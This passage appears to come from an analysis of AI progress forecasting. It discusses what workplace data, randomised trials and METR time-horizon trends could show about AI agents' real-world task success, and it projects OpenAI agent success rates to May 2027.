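Workplace data can show that longer time horizons have stopped leading to better work, though only more tests can show that the horizons themselves have stopped doubling. The clearest evidence would come from a company that ran each new system on a fixed sample of its own tasks. If METR's horizons grew tenfold and the success rate on that sample hardly changed, forecasters should stop using the trend to predict when AI will do such work. A randomised trial could provide similar evidence if the developers were skilled with AI and committed to a list of tasks beforehand, so that they couldn't withhold the ones AI would speed up most.

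Low usage at companies that could afford the tools would only show slow adoption. So would weak national productivity growth, or a high share of code changes involving a person at companies that require human approval for every change. These findings would still matter to anyone forecasting jobs or economic growth, which depend on adoption as well as ability. Heavy usage with no extra output is harder to interpret. The agents may be producing work that nobody needs, or they may be doing useful work that is waiting for computing power or human review.

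If agents' odds of success at OpenAI keep growing as they did from March to October, they will complete about 71% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 66% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in May 2027. At the current pace, METR's horizons would more than triple between October and May. If they did but OpenAI's success rates stayed near their October levels of 46% and 35%, and its researchers hadn't started assigning harder tasks, that would be strong evidence that the benchmark had stopped tracking this kind of work.
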